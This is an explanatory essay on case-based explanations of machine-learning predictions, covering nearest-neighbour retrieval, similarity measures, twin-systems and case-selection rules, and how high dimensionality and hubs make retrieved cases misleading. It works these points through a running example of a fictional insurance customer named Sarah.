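# Explaining a model's prediction by similar past cases: how it works and when the evidence misleads

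## What is a case-based explanation, and what can it claim?

A case-based explanation supports a model's prediction by showing past cases that resemble the present one. Researchers also call it an example-based explanation. The model can be any program that takes a description of a person, an image or a record and makes a prediction. The past cases come from a case library, a store of cases with known outcomes, which is often the same data the model learned from. Some displays describe a single past case in detail, while others show only how many of the similar cases had each outcome.

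Two templates from research on how people judge automated decisions illustrate the range. One explains a model's prediction of the risk that a defendant, Iliana, would reoffend. *Position* (Dodge, 2022), a paper that argues against the whole method, quotes it: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)". In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) had trained the model on data about defendants in Florida, using only a handful of features, such as race, age band, the degree of the charge and the number of prior convictions. The ten people were "identical" to Iliana only on those features and may have differed from her in everything else.

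In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) wrote the other template by hand for a fictional car insurer. Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years, covers 800 miles a month and does a fifth of her driving at night. The insurer's system has refused her the cheapest premium. Her message begins "This decision was based on thousands of similar cases from the past" but describes only one, a previous customer named Claire, aged 38, who drove 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night and had one accident in the following year. Unlike Iliana's display, which gives a count but describes no individual case, Sarah's message describes one case and mentions thousands of others without giving a count.

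### Prediction by nearest neighbours

Both templates are based on k nearest neighbours, one of the simplest prediction methods in machine learning. The method stores past cases and their outcomes. When a new case arrives, it computes the distance from that case to every stored one, finds the k closest, and predicts their most common outcome. The rule for computing closeness is called the similarity measure, and the k closest cases are called the neighbours.

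Suppose Sarah is the present case, and the insurer looks at only two features, monthly miles and the share of driving at night. Its library has six past customers. Claire's figures come from the template, and the other five drivers are invented. With miles measured in hundreds and the night share in tenths, Sarah is at (8, 2) and Claire is at (8.5, 2.5), so the straight-line distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7.

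| Past customer | Miles per month | Share at night | Distance from Sarah | Accident in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claire | 850 | 25% | 0.7 | yes |
| Driver B | 700 | 20% | 1.0 | no |
| Driver C | 900 | 30% | 1.4 | yes |
| Driver D | 800 | 40% | 2.0 | no |
| Driver E | 600 | 10% | 2.2 | no |
| Driver F | 1,200 | 50% | 5.0 | yes |

With k = 1, the method uses only Claire's case and predicts an accident. With k = 3 it still predicts an accident, because two of the three nearest drivers had one. That share, two thirds, is the neighbour frequency. With k = 5 the frequency drops to two fifths and the prediction changes to no accident, although nothing about Sarah or the library has changed. The nearest neighbour also depends on the units. If the features are measured in single miles and percentage points, it is driver D, who had no accident, at a distance of 20 against Claire's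 50. Someone has to choose the features, their scale and k before the method can find any neighbours.

### Two kinds of model behind the same display

A model that predicts in this way computes its answer from the neighbours. If the insurer used the table above with k = 3, showing Sarah those three drivers would show her the whole vote. *CogCBR* describes a system of this kind that screens people for neurodegenerative disease, using wearable sensors to record how they walk. Past cases vote on the new one, with closer cases given more weight, so the cases a clinician sees are the ones that produced the result.

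Most models work differently. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each feature by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Dodge cites 2021 figures from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, in which about 80 per cent of respondents used linear or logistic regression and at most 3.3 per cent can have used nearest neighbours. If the case library were deleted, a nearest-neighbour model could no longer make predictions, while a trained logistic regression would give exactly the same answers as before. All the past cases together shaped its weights, and the ten closest to Iliana had no special role when the model scored her.

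A developer can still attach neighbours to such a model by running a separate search and printing the results next to the prediction, which is how Iliana got her ten. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) surveyed 1,102 papers to trace the history of the idea. They call a neural network combined with a case-based system a twin-system.

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) defends this practice by treating the neighbours as a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the real model. This is reasonable because most learning methods are more likely to put two similar cases in the same class than to separate them. That is a fair point about most cases, but the paper grants that exceptions must exist, and it is easy to construct one for Sarah. One example is a model that adds her miles (in hundreds) to twice her night share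 (in tenths) and predicts an accident when the total exceeds 12.5. Sarah scores 12, so the model predicts no accident for her, but Claire scores 13.5, so it predicts one for Claire. An explanation using Sarah's three nearest neighbours would then show two drivers who had accidents, next to a prediction that she will not have one.

### Where the idea came from

Showing similar cases is what remains of a more ambitious approach, case-based reasoning, which grew out of Roger Schank's work at Yale. Schank held that people understand new situations largely by being reminded of old ones. According to *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994), the first program of this kind was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. The approach assumes that similar problems have similar solutions and that the problems one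 meets tend to recur (Leake, 1996, *CBR in Context*).

Aamodt and Plaza described case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves the most similar past case or cases and reuses their solution for the new problem, with changes where the two differ. It then revises the proposed solution after a real-world test or a teacher's verdict, and retains what it has learned for next time. As Dodge notes, an explanation usually keeps only retrieve and reuse. It therefore lacks the revise step, which catches errors, and the reuse is often just copying the old outcome. Kolodner (1992), in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, gives the example of a doctor who meets an unusual combination of symptoms, remembers an earlier patient and proposes the old diagnosis. Kolodner adds that the doctor still has to validate that diagnosis for the new patient.

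Cases also contain less information than they used to. Aamodt and Plaza would not have considered a row of feature values with a class label to be a typical case. CASEY, an early program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis along with the patient's findings. Sarah learns that Claire had an accident, but not why it happened or whose fault it was. This omission matters because Sarah's own record includes an accident that was not her fault.

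### Three claims in one display

Suppose the insurer had instead told Sarah that eight of the ten past customers most like her had an accident within a year. She could take this as a claim about the world (she is likely to have an accident), a claim about the model (it used these ten people to reach its prediction), or a justification (refusing her the cheapest premium is warranted because the insurer treats like customers alike). The Claire message can be read in all three ways, and participants in the study by Binns and colleagues filled in what was missing. One of them, faced with a case-based explanation of a refused promotion, said "I'm gonna assume that it looked at more than just John". The participant was guessing about a model that did not exist, because the researchers had made up the scenarios.

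The claims come apart completely. Keep the display fixed, eight accidents in ten, and change what lies behind it.

Suppose the library is a fair sample and about 80 per cent of drivers with Sarah's profile have an accident within the year. The claim about the world is then true. The other two claims are false, because the prediction came from a logistic regression that did not retrieve any past cases, and the insurer had given all ten of the earlier customers the cheapest premium when they were in Sarah's position.

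Now suppose the insurer uses a nearest-neighbour model with k = 10, so that these ten customers did produce the prediction. The library consists mostly of people who had already made a claim, but among all drivers like Sarah only one in ten has an accident. The display therefore shows correctly how the model made its prediction but misstates Sarah's risk. The ten again had the cheapest premium, so she has not been treated as they were.

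In the final case, the library is still lopsided and the model is again the logistic regression, but the insurer refused the cheapest premium to all ten drivers, as it does to every driver with a record like Sarah's. The only claim that remains true is that the insurer treated like cases alike. That may be a weak justification, since Sarah could reply that the insurer wronged the other ten drivers as well as her.

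Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and only some of it can come from the display. Whether the cases show that the accident is likely depends on how the library was filled and how many cases it holds. Checking whether the model used the cases requires examining its code. A claim of equal treatment requires a record of how the insurer or court decided earlier cases, and neither template contains one. The Iliana display counts reoffences but leaves out what the courts did with the ten people, and the Claire message gives her accident but not her premium. Some libraries do record decisions. Hüllermeier works with 172 mathematics journals that assessors had sorted into quality categories. There, a neighbour with similar scores but a better category bears directly on whether the assessors were consistent. It is not evidence of any later event, because the category is itself a judgement.

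Dodge makes a similar distinction using the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This answer describes banks. "I wanted the money in the bank" would make his reasoning transparent, and a justification would have to say why it was good for him to rob them. Dodge argues that case-based explanation, like Sutton's answer, describes the setting of a decision and does not justify it. (Three years earlier, Dodge and colleagues had written that such explanations attempt to justify a decision.) Dodge's view seems right when neighbours are used to explain some other kind of model. It is too harsh on nearest-neighbour models, where the cases do show how the system got its answer, and Dodge concedes that the explanation is at least sound there.

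### Why people reach for it

Much of the appeal of case-based explanation is that the evidence is concrete. A past customer with an age and a mileage is easier to understand than a table of coefficients, and because the customer existed, readers know such a person is possible. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, count this as an advantage over methods that generate artificial examples, which may not resemble the real data. In 1996, Leake made a commercial argument for showing users actual prior cases, since they would not trust a neural network that could not produce explanations, or rules they did not understand.

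The method is also convenient because a developer needs only a library and a similarity measure, not access to the model's internals. The same search will therefore work with a model bought from a vendor who discloses nothing. The library does have to be available and fit to show to strangers, and Dodge points out that a past customer's details can identify her even without a name. A search that doesn't use the model will also return the same neighbours for Sarah whichever model the insurer buys, and this independence weakens any claim about the model's reasoning.

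Case-based explanation also resembles the way many professionals argue. Doctors recall earlier patients. Leake describes a tax lawyer who defends a client's home-office deduction by citing similar cases in which it was granted, though the lawyer must also show that these are more relevant than the cases in which it was refused. A valuer prices a house from recent sales of comparable houses nearby, then adjusts the price up for an extra bedroom and down for a missing garage. A list of similar cases usually doesn't include such adjustments, so the reader has to make them.

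## How does a system find and select the cases it shows?

A program that shows similar cases next to a prediction works in five steps. It encodes the present case and the past ones as numbers, measures how far apart they are, searches the library for close cases, applies a rule to choose which ones to show, and displays those with their outcomes. The developer makes choices at every step, and readers of the display rarely learn what those choices were.

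### Encoding the cases

The simplest encoding stores a case as a row of feature values, such as Sarah's mileage and night share. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025) also describes libraries that hold cases as linked objects or as text. Developers often put numerical features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They turn categories, such as the make of a car, into columns of zeros and ones.

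Images don't come with features of this kind, so a neural network has to produce them by converting each image into a representation, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a system that does this for microscope slides. The program cuts each slide into small patches, and a foundation model (a large network trained beforehand for general use) turns each patch into a representation. Each slide then has many representations, so the program compares slides with a modified form of Chamfer similarity. The basic form pairs each patch of one slide with the most similar patch of the other and averages the similarity scores.

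### Distance on raw and weighted features

The straight-line distance used for Sarah counts every feature equally. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, use raw features to retrieve cases when looking for malicious circuits hidden in chips. Their program describes each logic gate by five numbers, such as its distance from the chip's nearest input, and retrieves the five most similar gates from the training data. An engineer might see that four of the five were trojans. Whitten and colleagues report a 96.51 per cent correspondence between predictions and the retrieved cases. This is weak evidence for the distance they chose, because harmless gates outnumber trojans 158 to one in their data, so most neighbours would agree under almost any distance.

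Raw distance also ignores the model. To bring it in, a developer can weight each feature by its importance to the prediction. The weighted Euclidean distance between cases x and x′ is

d(x, x′) = √( Σᵢ (wᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ))² )

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. (Some versions put the weight outside the square.) Recall the model that adds Sarah's miles, in hundreds, to twice her night share, in tenths, and predicts an accident above 12.5. Its weights are 1 and 2. Claire's distance from Sarah rises from 0.7 to √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.1, while driver B, who has the same night share as Sarah, stays at 1.0 and becomes the nearest neighbour. Weights taken from the model's coefficients also solve the problem of units. If the insurer records single miles instead of hundreds, the differences grow a hundredfold, the coefficient shrinks by the same factor, and the distance stays the same.

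Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their length:

cos(x, x′) = Σᵢ xᵢ x′ᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖), where ‖x‖ = √( Σᵢ xᵢ² )

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. A driver who covers 400 miles a month, a tenth of them at night, would score a perfect 1 against Sarah, because both of her figures are double his. That makes it a poor measure for drivers, but it is common for network representations, where the pattern across the numbers tends to matter more than their overall size. *CheXtriev* (2026), which finds similar chest X-rays, and *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) both use it. If a program first scales every representation to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos, so both measures rank the past cases in the same order.

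### Distance inside the network

Keane and Kenny trace the use of internal representations to a 1999 proposal by Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia. Caruana's group suggested comparing patients by the activations of the network's hidden units, the intermediate numbers it computes before making a prediction. Two patients with different records could then count as similar if they produced similar activations.

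Activations include information that has little to do with the prediction being explained. In most classifiers the last step is linear, so the score for class c is Σⱼ w꜀ⱼ zⱼ plus a constant, where zⱼ is the activation of unit j and w꜀ⱼ is its weight towards that class. A program can compare cases by the products w꜀ⱼ zⱼ, known as contributions, instead of by their activations. A unit with no weight towards the predicted class then has no effect on the comparison, however active it is. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that this tends to retrieve cases that the network puts in the same class, for similar reasons.

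Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, compared retrieval by activations with retrieval by a refined form of contributions on 10,000 photographs, using a library of 100,000 training images. For each photograph they retrieved eight neighbours and counted how many belonged to the class the network had predicted. The average share was 71.3 per cent with contributions and 65.4 per cent with activations. Some of that gain comes from the design, because the program computes contributions for the predicted class, which favours neighbours from that class. For example, the network labelled a photograph of a picket fence as a space heater with 90 per cent confidence. Retrieval by contributions returned four space heaters, while retrieval by activations returned two real picket fences among its neighbours.

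*Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, by Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, goes further and compares only the model's outputs. Two steel plates are similar if the model gives them nearly the same probability for each of seven types of fault. By that measure, Sarah's perfect match could be someone who drives 1,200 miles a month and never at night, since both score 12, though she may be surprised to hear that they are similar.

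A system can also compare gradients, the changes each case would make to the network's weights if used for training. Cosine similarity of gradients did best in the tests reported in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), while some other measures failed to meet minimal requirements. One test replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, which should change the results of any measure that depends on the model. Raw distance can't pass such a test because it doesn't use the weights. These tests don't establish whether any of the measures captures the likeness that matters to a doctor or a driver.

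### Weights from a local model

A developer who can't inspect a model's internals can still estimate how much weight it gives each feature by varying the inputs and recording its predictions. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, did this for a neural network that predicted blood alcohol from a person's weight, sex, last meal, drinking time and number of drinks. Their program makes artificial copies of the present case, changing one feature in each, and records the network's prediction for every copy. It then fits a linear regression to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the present case. The sizes of the regression coefficients become the feature weights in a search of the real training cases for the nearest neighbour.

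Closer copies have to count more because the network's predictions follow a curve. Blood alcohol rises for a while after the last drink and then falls, so a straight line fitted through distant points could get the current slope badly wrong. Sarah's model is already linear, so the method would return weights of 1 and 2 from any starting point. In the blood-alcohol network, the weights vary from person to person. For a man who had drunk nothing, only the number of drinks mattered.

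The regression can also supply adjustments for the differences between two cases, much as a house valuer does when comparing houses. In one example, the network predicted an alcohol level of 26 for a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The man in the retrieved case had a level of 21 after drinking 9.6 units over 270 minutes. The accompanying text explained that the longer time and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's level.

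Olsson and colleagues object that Nugent and Cunningham gave no theoretical reason for using regression coefficients in a similarity measure. A decent informal reason is that a feature's coefficient times a difference in that feature is roughly how far the difference moves the prediction. The computation required is a bigger obstacle, because the program must build and test a new set of artificial cases for every explanation. Poché and colleagues doubt that this is practical for many cases or for inputs with many features.

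### Twin-systems

Keane and Kenny's twin-systems apply the same idea to neural networks in general. They define a twin-system as a neural network and a case-based system, usually k nearest neighbours, that run as separate modules on the same dataset. The network makes the predictions, and the case-based system explains them by retrieving cases using feature weights taken from the network. In their example, a network predicts house prices. If its weights show that it relies on location far more than on the number of rooms, the nearest-neighbour module searches for past sales in the same area.

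For their survey, Keane and Kenny picked out 379 papers and read 90 of them in full. Only 34 described true twin-systems, and these covered 21 distinct systems, the first from 1999. In most of the rejected papers, the network supplied features or weights to a case-based system that made the predictions itself. Fewer than five of all the papers they examined had adequately tested whether the cases helped users.

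The survey also found an early series of experiments by a Korean group. For one of their measures, sensitivity, they set a feature to zero, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and averaged the change over the training data. This gives a single set of feature weights for all cases. The group later found that weights specific to each case worked much better, but they got these from a network trained to produce weights instead of predictions, so the technique couldn't explain an existing model.

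*Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks Using Case-Based Reasoning* (Kenny and Keane, 2019) reports two experiments comparing ways to set the weights, in which a contributions-based method called COLE did best. *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), an overview, reports that the best results came from DeepLIFT, a technique that traces a prediction back through the network. LIME, which fits local linear models much as Nugent and Cunningham did, was not appreciably better than the simpler global weights. Whether local weights are an improvement therefore depends largely on how the developer obtains them.

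### Searching the library

The simplest search computes the distance from the present case to every past case. This is exact but slow for a large library, so programs encode the past cases once, store the results and build an index. Olsson and colleagues point out that an index can skip cases safely if the distance satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If the present case is 10 units from some landmark, and a group of past cases all lie within 2 units of that landmark, then every case in the group is at least 8 units from the present case. A program that has already found k closer cases can skip the group.

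Many current systems use FAISS, an open-source library for nearest-neighbour search. *CheXtriev* uses it for exact search, comparing the query with every stored X-ray. For larger collections, Caicedo and colleagues suggest approximate methods, which search only a promising part of the collection and may miss a true nearest neighbour.

### Four rules for choosing what to show

Suppose four new invented drivers, G, H, J and K, bring the insurer's library to ten past customers. The table gives each one's distance from Sarah, first on raw features and then with the model's weights of 1 and 2.

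| Past customer | Miles per month | Share at night | Raw distance | Weighted distance | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver B | 700 | 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | no |
| Claire | 850 | 25% | 0.7 | 1.1 | yes |
| Driver G | 950 | 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | no |
| Driver H | 620 | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8 | no |
| Driver J | 750 | 10% | 1.1 | 2.1 | yes |
| Driver C | 900 | 30% | 1.4 | 2.2 | yes |
| Driver K | 1,040 | 20% | 2.4 | 2.4 | yes |
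| Driver E | 600 | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 | no |
| Driver D | 800 | 40% | 2.0 | 4.0 | no |
| Driver F | 1,200 | 50% | 5.0 | 7.2 | yes |

Three of the five drivers nearest to Sarah by raw distance had an accident, but only two of the five nearest by weighted distance did. The next example keeps the weighted distance and the model's prediction that Sarah will not have an accident, and changes only the selection rule.

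| Selection rule | Drivers shown | Farthest | Had an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five nearest | B, Claire, G, H, J | 2.1 | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone within 2.5 | B, Claire, G, H, J, C, K | 2.4 | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| The five nearest with the predicted outcome | B, G, H, E, D | 4.0 | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| The nearest with each outcome | B, Claire | 1.1 | 1 of 2 (50%) |

All four displays are accurate, and all could carry the heading "drivers similar to you".

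A program that selects the k nearest cases always finds k of them, even if the nearest is far away, and their outcomes can vary. This causes problems when an outcome is rare. For example, the salivary gland archive has only two cases of some tumours, so when one of the two is the present case, at least four of its five nearest neighbours must have a different diagnosis.

A similarity threshold fixes how close a case must be and lets the number of cases vary. Sarah would get seven drivers at a distance threshold of 2.5, three at 1.6 and none at 0.9. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that thresholds are easier to check than nearest-neighbour selection. Given the distance rule, Sarah could check that Claire is within 2.5 using only their two records, but she would need the whole library to check that driver B is her nearest neighbour.

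The third rule fixes the number of cases and their outcome, but not how close they must be. To find five drivers without an accident, the program goes as far as driver D and skips four closer people who had one. The accident rate among the selected drivers is zero per cent because of the rule, and it would be zero in any library with enough accident-free drivers, so it is useless for estimating Sarah's risk.

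Choosing the nearest case from each class also fixes in advance the percentage of displayed cases with each outcome, at 50 per cent for two outcomes and 20 per cent for five. This rule is meant to help users compare outcomes. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used it for photographs of birds, where several species can look almost identical. It showed one picture from each of the network's five most probable species so that users could see the main alternatives, whereas earlier displays had shown five pictures of the predicted species.

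### The nearest unlike neighbour

With two possible outcomes, the last rule always shows the nearest unlike neighbour, the most similar past case whose outcome differs from the prediction. If h(x) is the model's prediction for the present case and y′ is the outcome of past case x′, then

NUN(x) = arg min d(x, x′), over past cases with y′ ≠ h(x)

which means the case with the smallest distance among those that satisfy the condition. For Sarah this is Claire. She is 1.1 away, hardly farther than driver B at 1.0, so the nearest evidence against the prediction is about as close as the nearest evidence for it. A display with only accident-free drivers would have hidden this. The comparison also shows which differences accompany the other outcome, in this case 50 more miles a month and slightly more night driving.

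*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses this definition because the contrasting case is always a real one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) instead defines the nearest unlike neighbour by the model's prediction for the past case, not its recorded outcome. Claire meets both definitions, but without her they would pick different people. The definition by outcome would pick driver J, who had an accident that the model would not have predicted. The definition by prediction would pick driver G, for whom the model predicts an accident that never happened. Driver G helps to show where the model's prediction changes, while driver J is evidence that people like Sarah do have accidents.

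Real cases also have a drawback when the library is sparse. The nearest unlike neighbour may be far away and differ in many features at once, which leaves the reader unsure which of them mattered. A method called NICE addresses this by copying values from the unlike neighbour into the present case until the prediction changes. Giving Sarah Claire's mileage raises her score to 12.5, which is not quite enough. Giving her Claire's night share raises it to 13, and the model now predicts an accident. The insurer could tell Sarah that five more percentage points of night driving would have changed her prediction, but the driver in that comparison is not a real past customer. Other systems use the unlike neighbour only as a reference point for finding more extreme cases that still support the prediction.

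### What the reader sees

The display can include or omit most of this information. The pathology system shows a ranked list of archive cases, each with its slide and diagnosis, so the pathologist can look at the tissue and reject a poor match. Sarah can't do that with only a count, such as "0 of 5 had an accident". If the insurer also showed the selection rule and the distances, she could at least see that it had left out everyone with an accident, and that driver D was four times as far from her as driver B.

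*CheXtriev* adds a map of the regions that made two X-rays similar. The program covers one anatomical region of the retrieved image at a time and recalculates the cosine similarity. A large drop means the match depended on that region. If covering the heart hardly changes the score, a doctor worried about the heart knows that the match depended on something else.

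## Are the retrieved cases similar in the ways that matter?

Whether the driver nearest to Sarah resembles her in ways relevant to accidents depends on which features the insurer recorded, how many it recorded and how it scaled them.

### Units, irrelevant features and missing ones

The table below compares Sarah with three of the past customers. Monthly miles are in hundreds in every row, and only the unit for the night share changes. In the last row, the night share is in tenths again, and the insurer has added the final digit of the policy number, which is 3 for Sarah and driver D, 7 for Claire and 8 for driver B.

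| How the insurer sets up the distance | Claire | Driver B | Driver D | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night share in tenths | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Claire |
| Night share in percentage points | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | Driver B |
| Night share as a fraction of 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Driver D |
| Tenths, plus the policy digit | 4.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | Driver D |

Of the three, only Claire had an accident, so the choice of unit determines whether Sarah's closest match is someone who had one. The policy digit has nothing to do with driving, but it can differ by as much as nine, so it outweighs the two features that matter.

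Standardising the features removes the problem of units but makes the distance between two customers depend on who else is in the library. Among the ten past customers from the previous section, Claire is still the nearest to Sarah after standardising, at 0.50 against driver B's 0.56. Adding one van driver who covers 1,500 miles a month, a fifth of them at night, increases the spread of mileage, so each mile counts for less. Driver B is then nearer than Claire, at 0.39 against 0.48, even though the data for Sarah, Claire and driver B haven't changed.

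Weights taken from a good model would help, because they would be near zero for the policy digit. Hüllermeier argues that default measures like straight-line distance are typically not meaningful without weights, and that weights alone may not be enough because features interact. A fifth of Sarah's driving is 160 miles a month in the dark, but a fifth is only ten miles for someone who drives 50 miles a month, so no single weight on the night share suits both drivers.

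Weights also can't make up for a feature that the insurer never recorded. Dodge mentions risk tolerance and alcohol consumption as possible predictors of accidents that Sarah's message leaves out, and describes omitting them as a projection, like flattening a solid object into its shadow. Suppose that only drinking and mileage matter, and that we measure how far each past driver differs from Sarah on both.

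| Past driver | Difference in drinking | Difference in mileage | True distance | Distance without drinking | Distance without mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |

The true order, from most to least similar to Sarah, is P, Q, R. If the insurer doesn't record drinking, the order becomes Q, P, R, and Q appears identical to Sarah even though Q's drinking differs most from hers. If the insurer records drinking but not mileage, the order is R, P, Q. Like Q, the ten people "identical" to Iliana may have matched only on the features that were recorded.

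Dodge contrasts this with chess, where the position of the pieces is a complete description and the best move may well be the same on two nearly identical boards. Decisions about people rarely come with a complete description, and Dodge expects this to hurt case-based explanation more than other methods, because it relies so heavily on distance. That seems right for claims about the world, but it doesn't apply to claims about the model, since a model that never received data on drinking does treat Q and Sarah as the same. Dropping a feature also sometimes improves the distance, as with the policy digit.

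Even with the right features, the same distance between two cases can change the model's prediction in some parts of the feature space and not in others. Claire and Sarah are only 0.7 apart on the raw features, but the insurer's model predicts an accident for Claire and not for Sarah. A driver who covers 300 miles a month, a tenth of them at night, scores 5, far below the model's cut-off of 12.5. No one within 0.7 of that driver can score above 6.6, so everyone that close gets the same prediction.

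### Many features

Distance becomes less informative as the number of features grows, which is a problem for an insurer that records dozens more to avoid missing any. Suppose the past cases fill a cube evenly, with one side for each feature, running from 0 to 1. A smaller cube that holds a share r of the cases has a volume of r, so with p features its edge is r^(1/p). With two features, the smaller cube is a square, and one that holds 1 per cent of the cases covers a tenth of each side. With ten features, the edge is 0.01^(1/10), or 0.63, as Bourel (2019) calculates in *Curse of dimensionality*. If monthly mileage ran evenly from 0 to 2,000, the 1 per cent of drivers around Sarah would span 1,260 miles of that range, and 63 per cent of the range of each of the other nine features.

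A bigger library helps little when cases have many features. In their lecture notes *MLISP*, Morgenshtern and Solomon calculate how large a cube must be to hold ten of 10,000 evenly spread cases. With two features, the cube spans 3 per cent of each feature's range. With ten features it spans 50 per cent, and with thirty more than three quarters. With ten features, the library would need 100 billion cases for a cube spanning a tenth of each range to hold ten of them.

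The notes also give an example of how this affects a prediction. The outcome is 1 at the centre of the space and falls quickly with distance, reaching 0.14 half a unit away. With ten features, the case nearest the centre is more than half a unit away in over 90 per cent of random samples, so its outcome is usually close to 0, although the correct prediction at the centre is 1.

Distances also become more alike as features are added. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that the distance to the nearest case approaches the distance to the farthest as the number of features grows, provided the spread of distances shrinks relative to their average. It usually does, because a squared distance is a sum with one term for each feature, and the large and small terms in a long sum tend to even out. If the features are independent and evenly spread,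 the standard deviation of the squared distance between two random cases is 84 per cent of its average with two features, 37 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with a hundred.

Beyer and colleagues used a million artificial cases to measure how fast the gap between the nearest and farthest distances shrinks as features are added. With one feature, the farthest case was roughly ten million times as far away as the nearest. With ten features, that ratio had fallen by a factor of about a million, and with twenty, the farthest case was only four times as far away. They also tested a real collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers. For 15 per cent of the queries, at least half of the collection lay within three times the distance of the nearest image.

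Data that have many features but vary in only two ways, such as points on a flat sheet inside a 100-dimensional space, still have the same contrast between near and far points as two-dimensional data. Nearest neighbours also remain meaningful if the cases form tight clusters and the present case falls inside one of them. This is encouraging for neural networks, since training a classifier tends to pull each class into a cluster. But if the present case falls outside every cluster, as an unusual patient might, choosing the nearest cluster is as unreliable as choosing the nearest point. Beyer and colleagues advise checking the distances between typical queries and the library before relying on a search. If the nearest case is not much closer than the average one, it may not be a useful match.

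### Cases that are close to everyone

Having many features also makes some cases turn up far too often. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each case appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, because each case has k nearest neighbours. With few features the counts stay fairly close to k, but with many features a small number of cases, called hubs, make up a large share of all the neighbours. Other cases, called antihubs, are hardly ever among the neighbours.

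They measured this by skewness, which is zero when counts are symmetrical around the average and rises when a few are very high. For 10,000 random points with k = 5, skewness was 0.12 with three features, 1.5 with twenty and 5.4 with a hundred. Across 50 real data sets, the correlation between the number of features and skewness was 0.62. The effect was weaker than in the artificial data, perhaps because real features overlap, so each adds less than a full dimension.

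Hubs still affect current systems. *HypRAG* (2026) tested searches of 100,000 text passages with 6,980 queries, each returning ten passages. With one common way of condensing a passage into a single representation, 97.45 per cent of the passages never came up. At least 30 per cent had to be missed, because the searches returned only 69,800 results in total. But those results came from only about 2,550 passages, which appeared an average of 27 times each. *HypRAG* attributes this to passages near the centre of the collection being fairly close to everything, so the search returns them whatever the query.

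In a hospital, a hub would be a past patient who appears next to the predictions for many unrelated people. A doctor looking at one display couldn't notice this, but the developer could by counting how often each past case appears across a batch of test queries. Antihubs are arguably the bigger problem, because one might be the best match for a patient with a rare condition and never be shown.

*MINER* (2026), a paper on finding rare objects in images, describes several corrections for hubs. One takes each past case's score and subtracts that case's average similarity to its own nearest neighbours. Suppose a hub scores 0.85 against the present case but averages 0.80 with its neighbours, while another case scores 0.80 but averages only 0.60. After the correction, the second case leads by 0.20 to 0.05. Another correction converts each distance into the probability that the two cases are close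 neighbours of each other. Radovanović and colleagues also point out that hubs don't arise if the program accepts every case within a fixed distance instead of the k nearest, which favours using a similarity threshold.

### What a score of 0.92 means

Someone has to decide what score is high enough to count as similar. Hüllermeier asks "How similar is similar?" and gives the example of a mathematics journal that assessors placed in category B. The explanation is that another journal with similar citation figures is also in B. The first journal's manager may well wonder whether the gap between the two is small, or large enough that her journal belongs in A.

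The number on the display doesn't help her much, because there are many ways to turn a distance into a score. Claire's raw distance from Sarah is 0.7. That becomes a similarity of 0.59 with the formula 1/(1 + d), 0.78 with e^(−d²/2), and 0.86 if we divide it by the largest distance in the library and subtract the result from 1. Cosine similarity on the original figures is 0.999. By that measure, 0.92 would be lower than anyone's score in the library, since the lowest of the ten, driver D, scores 0.976.

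Hüllermeier suggests explaining the gap by analogy. The manager could learn of two journals, one in A and one in B, that differ mainly in that the one in A publishes 100 more articles a year. She could also learn of a third journal, in A, that publishes 100 more articles a year than hers. She would then see that a gap of that size can separate the two categories. This is more informative than a score alone, though one such pair shows only that the gap made a difference in one case.

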